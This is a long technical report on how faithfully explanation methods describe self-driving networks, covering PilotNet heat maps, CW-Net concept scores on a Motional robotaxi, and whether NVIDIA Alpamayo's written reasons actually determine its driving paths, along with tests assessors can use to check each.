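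Plain gradient maps, which mark the pixels where a small change would most alter the output, changed substantially in both tests. Grad-CAM maps, which use gradients to weight the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, also changed substantially. Guided BackProp, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced nearly the same map no matter how much of the network was randomized. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, attribute its clean maps to that discarding step and to the local connections in convolutional networks, neither of which depends on training.

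Some results depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. With Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one, a bird remained visible after they had randomised many layers. But the signs of the values had changed, which a person looking at the picture would have missed. When they took signs into account, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost at once. They also found that a simple edge detector, which uses no network, makes pictures strikingly like some heat maps. Lane lines, kerbs and cars are full of edges, so an edge detector might make a persuasive heat map for driving too.

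VisualBackProp was not among the methods tested, but part of the result can be predicted from how it works. If an engineer randomised PilotNet's three fully connected layers, the steering would become useless but the map would stay exactly the same. Randomising the convolutional layers would change the numbers in the map, though perhaps not its general appearance. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes the randomisation test as a necessary condition that even a naive method should meet. The test cannot prove that a method is faithful, or that every map from a method that fails is wrong. PilotNet's shift test supports the maps of the network that NVIDIA tested, but a maker would have to repeat it after retraining the network.

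### The brake lamp and the network that "cheats"

Even a faithful heat map can show a network relying on the wrong thing. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to brake by copying a driver. Its camera can see a dashboard lamp that lights whenever the driver brakes. The lamp predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, so the network learns to brake when the lamp is on. It scores well on further recordings of the same driver. When the network drives the car itself, no driver presses the pedal, so the lamp stays off and the car does not brake for a pedestrian. If the dashboard were masked during training, the network would have to learn to brake from the sight of the pedestrian.

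The brake lamp is an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in experiments. They altered Atari games to show the player's previous action as a small symbol on the screen. In Pong, the network that saw the symbol predicted the expert's moves better than one that did not, but played worse. They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game, in which one of two otherwise identical networks received the car's recent path as an extra input. That network predicted held-out driving better, but drove little more than half as far and needed an average of 2.94 interventions, against 1.30 for the other. It also had more collisions, although the counts varied so much that this difference is less certain.

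A heat map could show that a network relies on the brake lamp, if someone looked at the map and knew what the lamp was. It would help less with a network that copies its own last action from a sequence of images, because the car's recent motion affects every pixel and has no location to highlight. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes this form of the problem as common and notes that de Haan and colleagues had shown their remedy only in simplified settings. That remedy was to train a network that can run with different inputs hidden, then find out by trial or by asking an expert which inputs it should use. Researchers were still working on the problem in 2025, when *GABRIL* used recordings of where people look to discourage the network from relying on irrelevant cues.

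PilotNet had a fault of this kind. In mid-2019 its scores in NVIDIA's simulator kept rising while its driving on real roads became less stable. The simulator replayed real recordings and distorted the images whenever the simulated car left the recorded path, using the same flat-ground method as in training. The distortions showed where the human driver had been, and the network had learned to steer by them. The team began to suspect this when networks trained only to stay in lane made perfect lane changes in simulation, in recordings where the human driver had changed lanes.

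Bojarski and colleagues measured the fault by driving the same road twice, once near the left edge of the lane and once near the right, and running the network on both recordings. A sound network should keep to the same line in both. Their score is the share of the human's offset that the network copies. If the human drove 1 m left of centre and then 1 m right, and the network drove 0.5 m left and 0.5 m right, the score is 50 per cent. Networks trained on the human's path often scored above 50 per cent. Networks trained on a human-marked lane centre scored below 5 per cent, and the cars drove well on real roads.

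PilotNet's in-car monitor included a heat map by 2020, but the team credits the discovery to odd behaviour in simulation. The map would probably not have helped, because some of the distortions were too subtle for people to see and others lay on objects beside the road that a good network might also use. A heat map that highlights a lamp post does not show whether the network used the post's position or its distortion in the image.

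### What the impossibility theorem covers

Assessors often want to know what would happen if something in the image were different. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a popular family of methods, those that are both complete and linear, cannot be relied on to answer this. A method is complete if its scores for all the features add up to the difference between the network's output for this input and its average output for a baseline, such as a black image. It is linear if, whenever a network is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP meet both conditions.

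Suppose two networks each have a single input feature, and both output 0 at the baseline and 3 at the feature's present value. By completeness, the feature's score must be 3 in both cases. Yet one network's output may be rising at that point while the other's is falling, so an engineer cannot tell from the score which way the steering will move if the feature increases slightly.

The theorem also requires that the feature can vary continuously around its present value, that the baseline includes values outside the range the question concerns, and that the class of possible networks is rich enough to combine any local behaviour with many different behaviours elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition. Under these conditions, no rule that uses only the scores can guarantee better results than guessing for every network in the class.

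That is a worst-case result, and a particular trained network may do better. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, in a calculation with polynomial models and in experiments on eight datasets. The theorem does not apply to plain gradients, which do describe the effect of a very small change. It also does not apply to VisualBackProp, whose values run from 0 to 1 and do not add up to a change in steering, but this does not show that VisualBackProp is reliable. They recommend running the network many times with altered inputs. PilotNet's shift test is a simple version of this.

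Features that carry the same information cause a different problem. The left and right lane lines usually agree, so a network can steer by either. In one pair of consecutive images from the VisualBackProp experiments, the left line vanished and the highlight moved to the right one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, argues that no ranking of such overlapping features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, because equally good models can rank them differently. A retrained network may therefore produce quite different maps without driving any differently. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes scoring groups of features instead. For a car, this would mean asking whether the steering depends on the lane lines together before asking which matters more.

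### The case for keeping the maps

Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA defend heat maps mainly as a debugging tool. They argue that developers need such tools to find hidden faults, because a neural network often works tolerably even when something is wrong with its design or training. In an earlier example of such a fault, from the VisualBackProp experiments, a network misjudged the steering-wheel angle on a sharp turn by 20.74 degrees, and the map showed that it was relying on a poor visual cue. This gives an engineer a reason to look for more sharp turns in the training data.

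This defence is reasonable for gross mistakes. If the map highlights the car's bonnet or a patch of sky, something is probably wrong. A sensible-looking map is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, since an untrained edge detector might produce one too.

Researchers still used heat maps in 2025 and 2026, but mostly with more caution. *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025) used them to check how a steering network's attention shifted when the researchers adapted it to Australian roads. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) used them to test simulators. If a network responds to different parts of a real image and its simulated copy, a matching output may be right for the wrong reason. The paper calls its maps a diagnostic approximation and warns that the explanation software is noisy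 and sensitive to its settings.

Other papers are more critical of heat maps. *Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that industrial driving software often adds them to a finished perception network, and cites work in which Grad-CAM highlighted road edges that the driving software had never used. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) argues that the maps show only the most prominent influence on a driving decision, although there are usually several. Partly for such reasons, some developers have turned to concept-based explanations, such as CW-Net, or to models that produce explanations in words, such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo.

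Tests of faithfulness also need checking. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, explains that the result of erasing highlighted regions can depend on the size of the erased pieces and what replaces them. On a road image, a black rectangle over a pedestrian may make the car brake because the rectangle resembles an obstacle. A tester could replace the pedestrian with plausible road surface, and erase an equal area of empty road for comparison.

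### A heat map as a run-time alarm

Heat maps can also be used to trigger an automatic alarm. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) trained a second network to predict the size of PilotNet's steering error, and found that its predictions were more accurate with heat maps as input than with camera images. The proposed system would alert the driver when the predicted error was more than five degrees.

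An alarm of this kind can work as long as the maps look different when PilotNet is about to make a mistake, even if they don't faithfully explain its steering. An assessor can test this by counting missed errors and false alarms. False alarms must be very rare, because at 30 images a second, one per thousand images would alert the driver about every 33 seconds. The second network also learns from the errors in its training data, so it may miss the unfamiliar failures for which a driver most needs a warning.

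### What an assessor may infer

An assessor may infer from a VisualBackProp map alone that the convolutional layers responded strongly to the highlighted region in that image. To claim that the region affected the steering, the maker also needs a test that compares erasing or shifting it with doing the same to a control region of the same size. Claims about other images need a sample, which the assessor should choose so that the maker cannot pick the best pictures. If 200 randomly chosen images all pass, the assessor can be 95 per cent confident that no more than 1.5 per cent would fail. That limit applies only to the kinds of road in the sample.

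None of this rules out that the network relies on a cue such as a brake lamp or a bent lamp post. To look for such cues, the assessor can ask which signals in the recordings would be missing or different when the network drives by itself, then have the manufacturer remove each one and run the car again.

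## CW-Net: concept explanations tested on a Motional robotaxi

PilotNet's heat maps show which pixels mattered, but an engineer has to work out why. CW-Net (concept-wrapper network) makes a driving planner base its choice of path on named concepts, such as "Close to cyclist", and displays their scores in the car. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Motional, a robotaxi developer, tested it on a self-driving car with a safety driver at the wheel. They reported the test in a 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. Nature published a revised version on 2 September 2026, with further studies of how people use the explanations.

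### How the planner chooses a path

The planner receives a list of road users from the perception stage, along with the map and the route, but no camera images. It builds on DriveIRL, which Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022) presented as the first learned planner to drive a car in dense city traffic using inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer specifies a reward and the software learns to maximize it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with recordings of people driving and looks for a reward under which their driving would score highly. DriveIRL was trained on more than 500 hours of expert driving in Las Vegas, and the planner in the CW-Net tests was trained on 80 hours.

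The planner works in four steps:

1. An encoder H turns the scene s into a list of numbers, h = H(s).
2. A generator G proposes k candidate paths, τ₁ to τₖ.
3. Another encoder, E, combines the scene with each path, zᵢ = E(h, τᵢ).
4. A reward layer R gives each path a score, rᵢ = R(zᵢ), which is higher the more the path resembles human driving.

The car follows the path with the highest score. An engineer can read the list of road users and draw the candidate paths on a map, but zᵢ is only a string of numbers, so nobody can tell why one path outscored another.

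### Replacing the scoring layer

CW-Net removes R and puts two new layers in its place. A concept classifier C turns zᵢ into a score for each concept, cᵢ = C(zᵢ). A new reward layer R′ then computes the path's score from the concept scores alone:

r′ᵢ = R′(C(E(h, τᵢ)))

The car again takes the path with the highest score. Researchers call this arrangement a concept bottleneck because everything that influences the decision must pass through the concepts.

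Kenny and colleagues kept the weights of H, G and E fixed and trained only C and R′, both at once. C learned from labels that gave the type of scene, such as "Approaching stopped vehicle". R′ learned to pick the same paths as the original planner. Its penalty was the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the original planner's choice, so the penalty was about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1.

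Suppose there are only two candidate paths and two concepts, and R′ doubles the score for "Approaching stopped vehicle" and subtracts the score for "Close to another vehicle". (These numbers are invented.)

| Candidate path | Approaching stopped vehicle | Close to another vehicle | Path's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.40 − 0.20 = 1.20 |
| Keep speed | 0.66 | 0.25 | 1.32 − 0.25 = 1.07 |

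The car brakes, and the dashboard shows the concept scores of the chosen path as percentages, so the driver sees 70 per cent for a stopped vehicle and 20 per cent for a close one. An engineer with access to R′ can also see that braking won by 0.13, of which 0.08 came from the stopped-vehicle concept and 0.05 from the close-vehicle concept.

### Good driving, poor classification

The preprint compares the two planners on the public nuPlan benchmark in closed-loop simulation, where the simulated car's own choices determine what it meets next. The original planner was competitive with the best entries in the nuPlan challenge but somewhat weak at starting from a standstill. According to the preprint, adding CW-Net changed every driving metric by less than 1 per cent, although its detailed results include two differences of 1.1 to 1.3 per cent, both in CW-Net's favour. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving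 Car* (Tomov, 2026), Motional's account of the Nature version, also gives a difference of less than 1 per cent.

The classifier did much worse. The preprint reports a mean accuracy of 54 per cent on recordings kept out of training. On average, the classifier found 77 per cent of real cases (recall), and 23 per cent of its positive answers were right (precision). At those averages, it would correctly detect a nearby cyclist in 77 of 100 scenes that had one, and falsely report one in about 258 other scenes.

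Some of the false detections may be labelling errors. If a scene was labelled only as "Approaching stopped vehicle" but also contained a cyclist, a correct detection of the cyclist would count as an error. The classifier in the Nature version may also perform differently. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* says the team trained CW-Net on 130 million examples, with several labelled concepts in each scene. But The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that the published paper's supplementary results still contain classification errors.

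### Three unexpected stops

Kenny and colleagues ran the preprint's road tests on a closed course and a private lot. An experienced safety driver sat at the wheel, with a support engineer and a researcher in the car. The dashboard showed the detected objects on a map, the planned path and the concept percentages. A wrapper ran between the planner and the car's controls to turn the experimental planner's path into a safe, drivable one. *Lab2Car* (2024) describes how the wrapper corrected the unsafe behaviour of another planner, Urban Driver, on Motional's cars.

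In one place the car repeatedly stopped just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the reason, but the display showed a high score for "Close to another vehicle", and there were parked vehicles beside the car. The driver manually drove the car farther from them and switched self-driving back on. The score fell and the car set off.

This is the weakest of the three cases. Moving the car away from the parked vehicles probably also changed its position relative to the zone. Moving the vehicles and leaving the car in place would have been a cleaner test. The team also ran this case on a variant of CW-Net that computes the concept scores alongside the decision without affecting it, so the bottleneck does not guarantee that the scores explain the decision. The evidence for the explanation is that the score rose and fell as the car stopped and started, both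 in this event and across the tests.

Elsewhere the car reliably stopped next to a traffic cone, and the driver thought the cone was the cause. But the score for "Approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although no vehicle was there, and the car stopped in the same place when the team removed the cone. The runs with and without the cone were nearly identical. After aligning them in time, Kenny and colleagues measured a distance of 1.12 between their concept scores and 1.6 between their speeds, whereas random events differed by more than 200 on average. Across the tests, the car tended to slow down whenever this concept score rose above 0.5.

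Removing the cone rules it out as the cause but does not show that the stopped-vehicle concept was, since the other concept scores could have contributed as well. The bottleneck makes this easy to check: an engineer could replay the recording, force the stopped-vehicle score to a low value for every path, and see whether R′ still leads to a stop. Even then, the engineer would not know what in the scene had raised the score. Kenny and colleagues concede that CW-Net can report a resemblance to training scenes with stopped vehicles, but not the reason for it. They suggest combining it with their earlier method, PW-Net, which compared the present scene with particular recorded examples.

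The third case involved a cyclist. In each run the driver approached the cyclist and switched on self-driving at a speed that felt safe, and the car continued at that speed. The car stopped safely every time, but the concept "Close to cyclist" never reached 1 per cent. The driver gradually noticed this and became more cautious. In the first round the car had built up speed from far back, but in the second the driver switched on self-driving closer to the cyclist and at a lower speed.

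When the team examined the recordings, they found that this caution was justified. Perception had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked suitable inputs for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist. The car's rule-based backup systems had overridden the planner and braked. Anyone judging the car only by its behaviour would have counted each of these runs as a success.

The concept score correctly suggested that the planner was ignoring cyclists, but it could not identify the fault. A score near zero could also mean that the training data contained too few cyclists or that the training method handled a rare label poorly, and the preprint's conclusion suggests both. The right repair depends on the cause, because more recordings of cyclists will not help a planner that receives no information about them. A low score does not even prove that a planner is ignoring a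 cyclist, since the cyclist might raise the score of another concept, such as "Approaching stopped vehicle". The team confirmed the fault by inspecting the planner's inputs and the paths it had chosen.

### What the user studies measured

The road tests covered three situations and, as far as the preprint describes them, one driver. Kenny and colleagues dropped a fourth situation. To test whether other people would respond the same way, they recreated the main events online for 120 participants. One group received CW-Net's explanations, while the other received a generic explanation, which kept the mental effort similar. Everyone then rated how much they agreed with the driver's mistaken first belief, for example that the car had stopped because of the cone.

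Average agreement with the wrong belief was 3.37 (SD 1.63) among those who saw CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 (SD 0.89) among those who did not. The gap is about 1.6 times the typical spread within a group, a large effect by the usual standards of psychology. The wider spread among those who saw the explanations suggests some of them still held the wrong belief.

The result mainly shows that people accept the explanations they are given. In all three situations the driver was wrong and the display pointed towards the truth, so a participant who believed every display would have done very well. The study did not include the opposite case, in which the driver is right and the display is misleading. With a precision of 23 per cent, such cases could be common. A fair test would include both kinds of case and measure whether people can tell them apart.

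The studies in the Nature version measured whether people could predict what the car would do, which is a more useful measure. The Rundown describes one online study with nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts, and another that analysed 99 people after attention checks. The larger study compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering, a more demanding comparison than a generic explanation. The researchers reported that concept explanations improved people's predictions, including of surprising events.

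The larger study's setting limits what it shows about a car driving itself. Tomov writes that the team collected data on public roads around Las Vegas and on a private track, but according to The Rundown, a person was driving during the public-road recordings for this study. The planner therefore did not decide the car's movements in those recordings. MIT News reports that the robotaxi's own tests took place on a private track.

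### What else the concept scores may carry

Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful because R′ receives only the concept scores. In the main design this is true by construction, a guarantee that PilotNet's heat maps lack. But it ensures only that the decision passed through scores labelled with concept names. If the scores also carry other information that helps with the decision, which researchers call leakage, the names no longer explain the decision fully.

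*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a faithful explanation of this kind. The model must detect the concepts properly, and each concept's score must encode only what the concept means. The preprint's classification figures show that CW-Net had trouble detecting concepts, and its formulas suggest that CW-Net cannot fully meet the second condition either.

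The training labels describe the type of scene, which is the same for every candidate path. If the concept scores were also the same for every path, R′ would give all the paths equal scores and the planner could not choose between them. The differences in concept scores between paths must therefore contain enough information to rank the paths. Some of that information reflects the concept's meaning, since a path that turns off before a stopped lorry is not approaching it. But the planner must also choose between braking gently and braking hard behind the same lorry, and "Approaching stopped vehicle" describes both paths equally well. In the invented example, the car brakes because of small differences of 0.04 on one concept and 0.05 on the other, which the driver does not see.

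Good driving despite poor concept classification may be another sign of leakage. If R′ used only whether each concept was present, frequent classification mistakes should have harmed the driving, but they did not. This evidence is only suggestive, because the original planner may have made the same mistakes and still driven well.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) list four causes of leakage: concept scores that can carry too much information, an incomplete set of concepts, an unsuitable final layer, and weak training on the concepts. At least two plausibly apply to CW-Net. Its scores are continuous, so R′ can respond differently to 0.71 and 0.74, while a driver reads both as "about 70 per cent". Its set of concepts is also limited, and MIT News mentions extending it as future work. If no concept covers an obstacle such as a fallen branch, any information about the branch that R′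 uses must be encoded in the scores of other concepts.

The preprint reports no test for leakage. One possible test uses Irrelevant Concept Contribution, a measure proposed in *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin, 2025). On a road with no cyclists, for instance, "Close to cyclist" should not affect the choice between two paths, and a tester can calculate from R′ whether it does. Another test would be to have people score the concepts for each path from written definitions, feed those scores to R′ in simulation, and compare the driving with that produced by the network's own scores. If the car drove much worse with the human scores, the network's scores must have contained information that the definitions leave out.

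A maker that wants to use CW-Net as evidence also has to say which planner the cars it sells will use. CW-Net imitates the original planner's choices, but similar average metrics do not prove that the two agree in every scene. If the maker tests a car with CW-Net and then sells it with the original reward layer, the explanations from the test describe a different planner from the one in customers' cars.

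### Faithful to the planner and true of the road

Even without leakage, a concept score describes the planner's internal state and may be wrong about the road. Beside the cone, the display indicated a stopped vehicle that did not exist. This was still a good explanation, because the planner was behaving as it did in scenes with stopped vehicles. With the cyclist, the score of below 1 per cent accurately described the planner's state even though it was wrong about the road.

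A driver therefore has to compare the display with the road, rather than read it like an ordinary warning lamp. A low score for cyclists does not mean that there are no cyclists, but if the driver can see one and the score has not risen, that mismatch is a reason to slow down or take over. A high score for a stopped vehicle on an empty road may warn the driver a moment before the car brakes needlessly. Both uses require the driver to watch the road, so the display suits test drivers and Level 2 better than Level 3.

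The explanation can also be faithful to the planner and still fail to explain the car's behavior. The backup systems stopped the car for the cyclist, but they are not among CW-Net's concepts, so the driver could not tell from the concept scores that a different part of the car had braked. A similar problem can arise whenever the wrapper changes the planned path. A display for ordinary drivers would at least need to show when another system has overridden the planner.

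A planner can also base its decisions on real features of the road for poor reasons. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that concept models, like opaque networks, fail to capture the true causal mechanisms behind their data. Suppose that in the training recordings drivers often stopped beside parked cars because a passenger was getting out. R′ could learn to stop whenever "Close to another vehicle" is high, with or without a passenger. The display would then be right about both the planner and the road, but the car would still get stuck. This is the brake-lamp problem with a concept in place of the lamp, but it is easier to find because an engineer can look up how much weight R′ gives each concept and judge whether that makes sense.

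### One planner and a display that takes time to read

Tomov describes the planner as an earlier experimental version with "notable gaps", which CW-Net could help to explain. Its mistakes were frequent and repeatable, which made it a good subject for a demonstration. A mature planner may make rarer and less regular mistakes. If a car brakes for no apparent reason once in 50,000 km, engineers cannot remove a cone and repeat the run to find the cause. According to The Rundown, the researchers describe CW-Net on their project page as a proof of concept that they tested in a limited number of scenarios with one type of planner. That planner had separate stages and ranked a set of candidate paths. An end-to-end network such as PilotNet has no such ranking, so engineers would have to adapt the method and test it again.

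The project page also says that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and that a production display must avoid distracting them. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 28 metres in the two seconds a driver might spend reading a few percentages. In the cyclist tests, the driver learned from the display over repeated runs and changed how the next run began. The tests did not measure whether a driver can read a score and take over in time to prevent a collision. The Rundown notes that an effect on crashes also remains unproven.

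The evidence is stronger for use by engineers, who can read the recorded scores at their own pace. Tomov says the explanation of the stops beside the cone helped the team eventually resolve the problem.

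## NVIDIA's Alpamayo: a driving model that states its reasons in words

CW-Net explains a planner through scores for a fixed list of concepts. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 instead generates a short reason, for example that it will stop for a pedestrian in the crosswalk, and then outputs a path. It is a vision-language-action model, a type that takes in camera images, generates text and drives. The British developer Wayve presented a forerunner, LINGO-1, in 2023 that described driving in words. Its 2024 successor, LINGO-2, could also drive.

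NVIDIA describes the model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). According to NVIDIA's fact sheet *LLM Info*, the company announced the open Alpamayo models in January 2026 and released the weights of the latest, Alpamayo 2 Super, on 4 August. Version 1.5, which can also answer users' questions, dates from 19 March, according to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5 10B* (2026).

### How NVIDIA labelled the reasons

To learn to write reasons, the model needs recordings of driving with reasons attached, but the drivers in the recordings never explained themselves. Somebody had to infer their reasons afterwards. The developers found three faults in earlier collections of such labels: vague advice to be cautious, irrelevant scenery such as sunny weather, and causes that came into view only after the driver had acted. Their own procedure works as follows:

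1. Choose a clip that contains a clear driving decision and mark a moment about half a second before the driver begins to react.
2. Using only the two seconds before that moment, list what could have influenced the driver.
3. Watch the next six seconds and choose at most one decision about speed, from a list of seven, and one about steering, from a list of eight.
4. Write a short explanation that connects the decision to the listed causes.

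The dataset has 700,000 video segments. The developers wanted people to verify about a tenth of the labels and left the rest to AI models such as GPT-5. To check the labels' quality, they had GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about 2,000 samples, and its answers agreed with those of human evaluators 92 per cent of the time. On this test, the structured labels scored 132.8 per cent higher for cause and effect than free-form text.

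GPT-5 thus graded labels it had probably helped to write, and the comparison with people only partly removes that concern. Even a perfect score would mean only that the label is a convincing explanation of someone else's decision. If a driver slowed because of a distant siren, the label may give the car ahead as the reason, and the model will learn that wrong explanation.

### From images to a sentence and a path

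In the paper's experiments, the model receives images from two front cameras and the car's recent motion. A language model, Cosmos-Reason, generates the reason one word fragment at a time. A smaller network then generates the path as 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, one pair for each tenth of a second. It starts with random numbers and moves them towards a plausible path in a few steps, a method called flow matching:

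new a = a + δ · v(a, o, reason)

Here a is the current set of numbers, δ is the step size, o is the images and recent motion, and v is the change the network has learned to predict. Suppose one acceleration value starts at 1 m/s² and the network predicts a change of −3 at every step. Five steps of 0.2 then give 0.4, −0.2, −0.8, −1.4 and −2.0, so the car brakes at 2 m/s².

The sentence may fail as an explanation because, in the formula, the path network receives o as well as the reason. Unlike CW-Net's final layer, it can therefore compute the path from the images without using the reason. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) sets a stricter condition for faithful reasoning, under which the images may affect the path only through the reasoning. A single sentence about a stopped truck could hardly meet that condition, since it gives neither the distance to the truck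 nor the curve of the road. The path network has to get those details from the images, which also contain everything it needs to make the decision without the sentence.

Writing the reason also took up 70 of the 99 milliseconds that the model needed to produce a path on an NVIDIA workstation chip. At 50 km/h, a car travels about a metre in 70 milliseconds.

### Rewarding agreement between text and path

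Training on the labels did not make the text and the path agree reliably. In one example, the text described stopping at a stop sign and then accelerating, but the path stopped halfway and never resumed. The developers therefore added reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers for the same scene, a program scores them, and training makes the above-average answers more likely. They used three kinds of reward:

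- **Reasoning:** another AI model compares the text with the labelled reason and gives it 0 to 5 points.
- **Consistency:** a program reduces the path to simple actions, such as gentle braking or steering left. The answer earns 1 point if these match the text on both speed and steering, and otherwise 0.
- **Path quality:** the path should stay close to the human driver's, without collisions or jerky motion.

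The developers tested the rewards on a small version of the model, with 0.5 billion weights.

| Training | Reasoning score | Consistency | Average path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| With reasoning reward | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| With reasoning and consistency rewards | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| With safety reward as well | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

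Rewarding the text alone raised its reasoning score by 45 per cent but made it less consistent with the path. If the text had controlled the path, the path should have changed to match the better text. The consistency reward restored the agreement, but it covers only the manoeuvre stated in the text. A path that slows down earns the reward whether the text gives the reason as a pedestrian, a van or a speed bump. Both scores also measure what the training had rewarded, so they are likely to make the result look better than it is.

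### Whether reasons improve the driving

The developers also fine-tuned the same network in three ways and measured its path error over six seconds on challenging recordings, counting the best of six attempts. The error was 0.994 m for the model trained on paths alone, 0.928 m for one that also wrote short action labels, and 0.868 m for one that also wrote reasons. About half of the improvement was therefore achieved with action labels, which don't state causes.

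In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, the model that states its reasons left the road in 11 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent for the model that does not. Close encounters fell from 4 to 3 per cent, a change smaller than the stated uncertainties of 3 and 2 percentage points. The average distance between incidents, excluding close encounters that were not the car's fault, was 0.86 km without reasons and 0.87 km with them. A test car also drove through city streets without intervention, but this demonstration gives no failure rate.

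Training on reasons therefore probably helps, at least with staying on the road. It could train the network to detect what is relevant in a scene, even if the path network does not use the sentence itself.

### A correct manoeuvre with a false reason

Suppose a car approaches a crosswalk at 10 m/s. A pedestrian is waiting at the kerb, and a van ahead is braking. The model writes "Slow down for the pedestrian" and the car slows to 4 m/s within three seconds. The manoeuvre is correct, and an annotator might well have written the same reason, so the answer would earn high marks for both reasoning and consistency. A tester then changes one thing at a time, with these invented results:

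| Change | Text | Speed after 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| None | Slow down for the pedestrian | 4 m/s |
| Tester replaces the text | Keep speed, the road is clear | 4 m/s |
| Tester erases the pedestrian | Slow down for the van | 4 m/s |
| Tester erases the van | Slow down for the pedestrian | 10 m/s |

When the van is erased and only the pedestrian remains, the car keeps its speed, which refutes the stated reason. Erasing the pedestrian instead does not refute it, because either the pedestrian or the van might have been enough to slow the car. An assessor who had accepted the original recording as evidence that the car yields to pedestrians would have been wrong, and the error could be fatal when a pedestrian steps out with no van in front.

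### Editing the reason

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind on four driving models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They kept the images fixed, replaced the model's text, and measured the average distance between the new path and the original. Because any rewording can shift a path slightly, they subtracted the shift that a harmless paraphrase produced. They also blanked the cameras to measure how far the path moves when the model can't see the road. The table gives their results in metres for 349 real driving events. AutoVLA is a research model from outside NVIDIA.

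| Change | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the text | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Put meaningless filler in its place | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Have a language model rewrite the decision | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Negate the decision with a fixed template | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Insert the decision from another scene | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Blank the cameras | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

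AutoVLA's path depended more on whether there was proper text at all than on its content. All three changes of content shifted Alpamayo-1.5's path, by up to a fifth as much as blanking the cameras did. However, deleting the text shifted the path no more than rewording it did. This suggests that Alpamayo-1.5 hardly depends on a stated reason to plan its path, although a false one can alter the path slightly.

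When a language model rewrote Alpamayo-1.5's decision, the end of the path moved by about 2.1 m on average. That would be a large response if the edit changed a small nudge from left to right, but a very small one if it replaced driving on with stopping, which at 10 m/s should move the end of the path by tens of metres.

A weak response to the edits is partly a good thing. If the cameras show a clear road, a car should not brake because somebody has inserted a sentence about a pedestrian. The edits create this kind of conflict, so they may understate how much the text affects the path when it agrees with the images. Even so, if the path follows the images whenever the two conflict, the text is at most a minor cause of the path.

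Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, gave Alpamayo-1.5 five false reasons in a scene where the car accelerates through a green light. One was that the light had turned red and the car must brake at once. None of the reasons changed the path, even when the researchers also hid the images and the recent motion. This was a single scene, and the average results from Manalu and colleagues show that text can affect this model's path. If the path doesn't change when the inserted text is the only input left, the tester should also check that the text reached the path network.

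A different test is to train models with and without written reasoning and compare them. In NVIDIA's comparison, the models trained with reasoning did better, but Manalu and colleagues cite work by Song and colleagues in which planning could remain strong without it. Song and colleagues proposed that the reasoning is a by-product of planning rather than its cause.

### Changing the scene

Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to remove the object that the model had given as its reason, along with the object's shadow and reflections. They did this for 157 objects with Alpamayo-1.5 and 164 with Alpamayo-R1. The text the models then wrote never treated the erased object as still present, which is good evidence that the text depends on the images.

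The path did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. Without the truck, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path hardly changed. Manalu and colleagues give examples of such mismatches but do not count them, so their frequency is unknown.

In unaltered scenes, Alpamayo-1.5's path ended on the side its text had announced in 71 of 155 cases, and Alpamayo-R1's did in 59 of 121, which is no better than a coin toss. On the same recordings, AutoVLA's path matched its text in 66 of 74 cases.

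This test may misjudge the Alpamayo models, whose text often describes a small nudge within the lane. At 15 m/s a car travels 96 m in 6.4 seconds, and on a bend with a radius of one kilometre the road shifts 4.6 m sideways over that distance. If a car correctly nudged half a metre to the left on a right-hand bend, it would still end up well to the right, and the test would count this as a contradiction. Measuring the path from the centre of the lane would avoid this.

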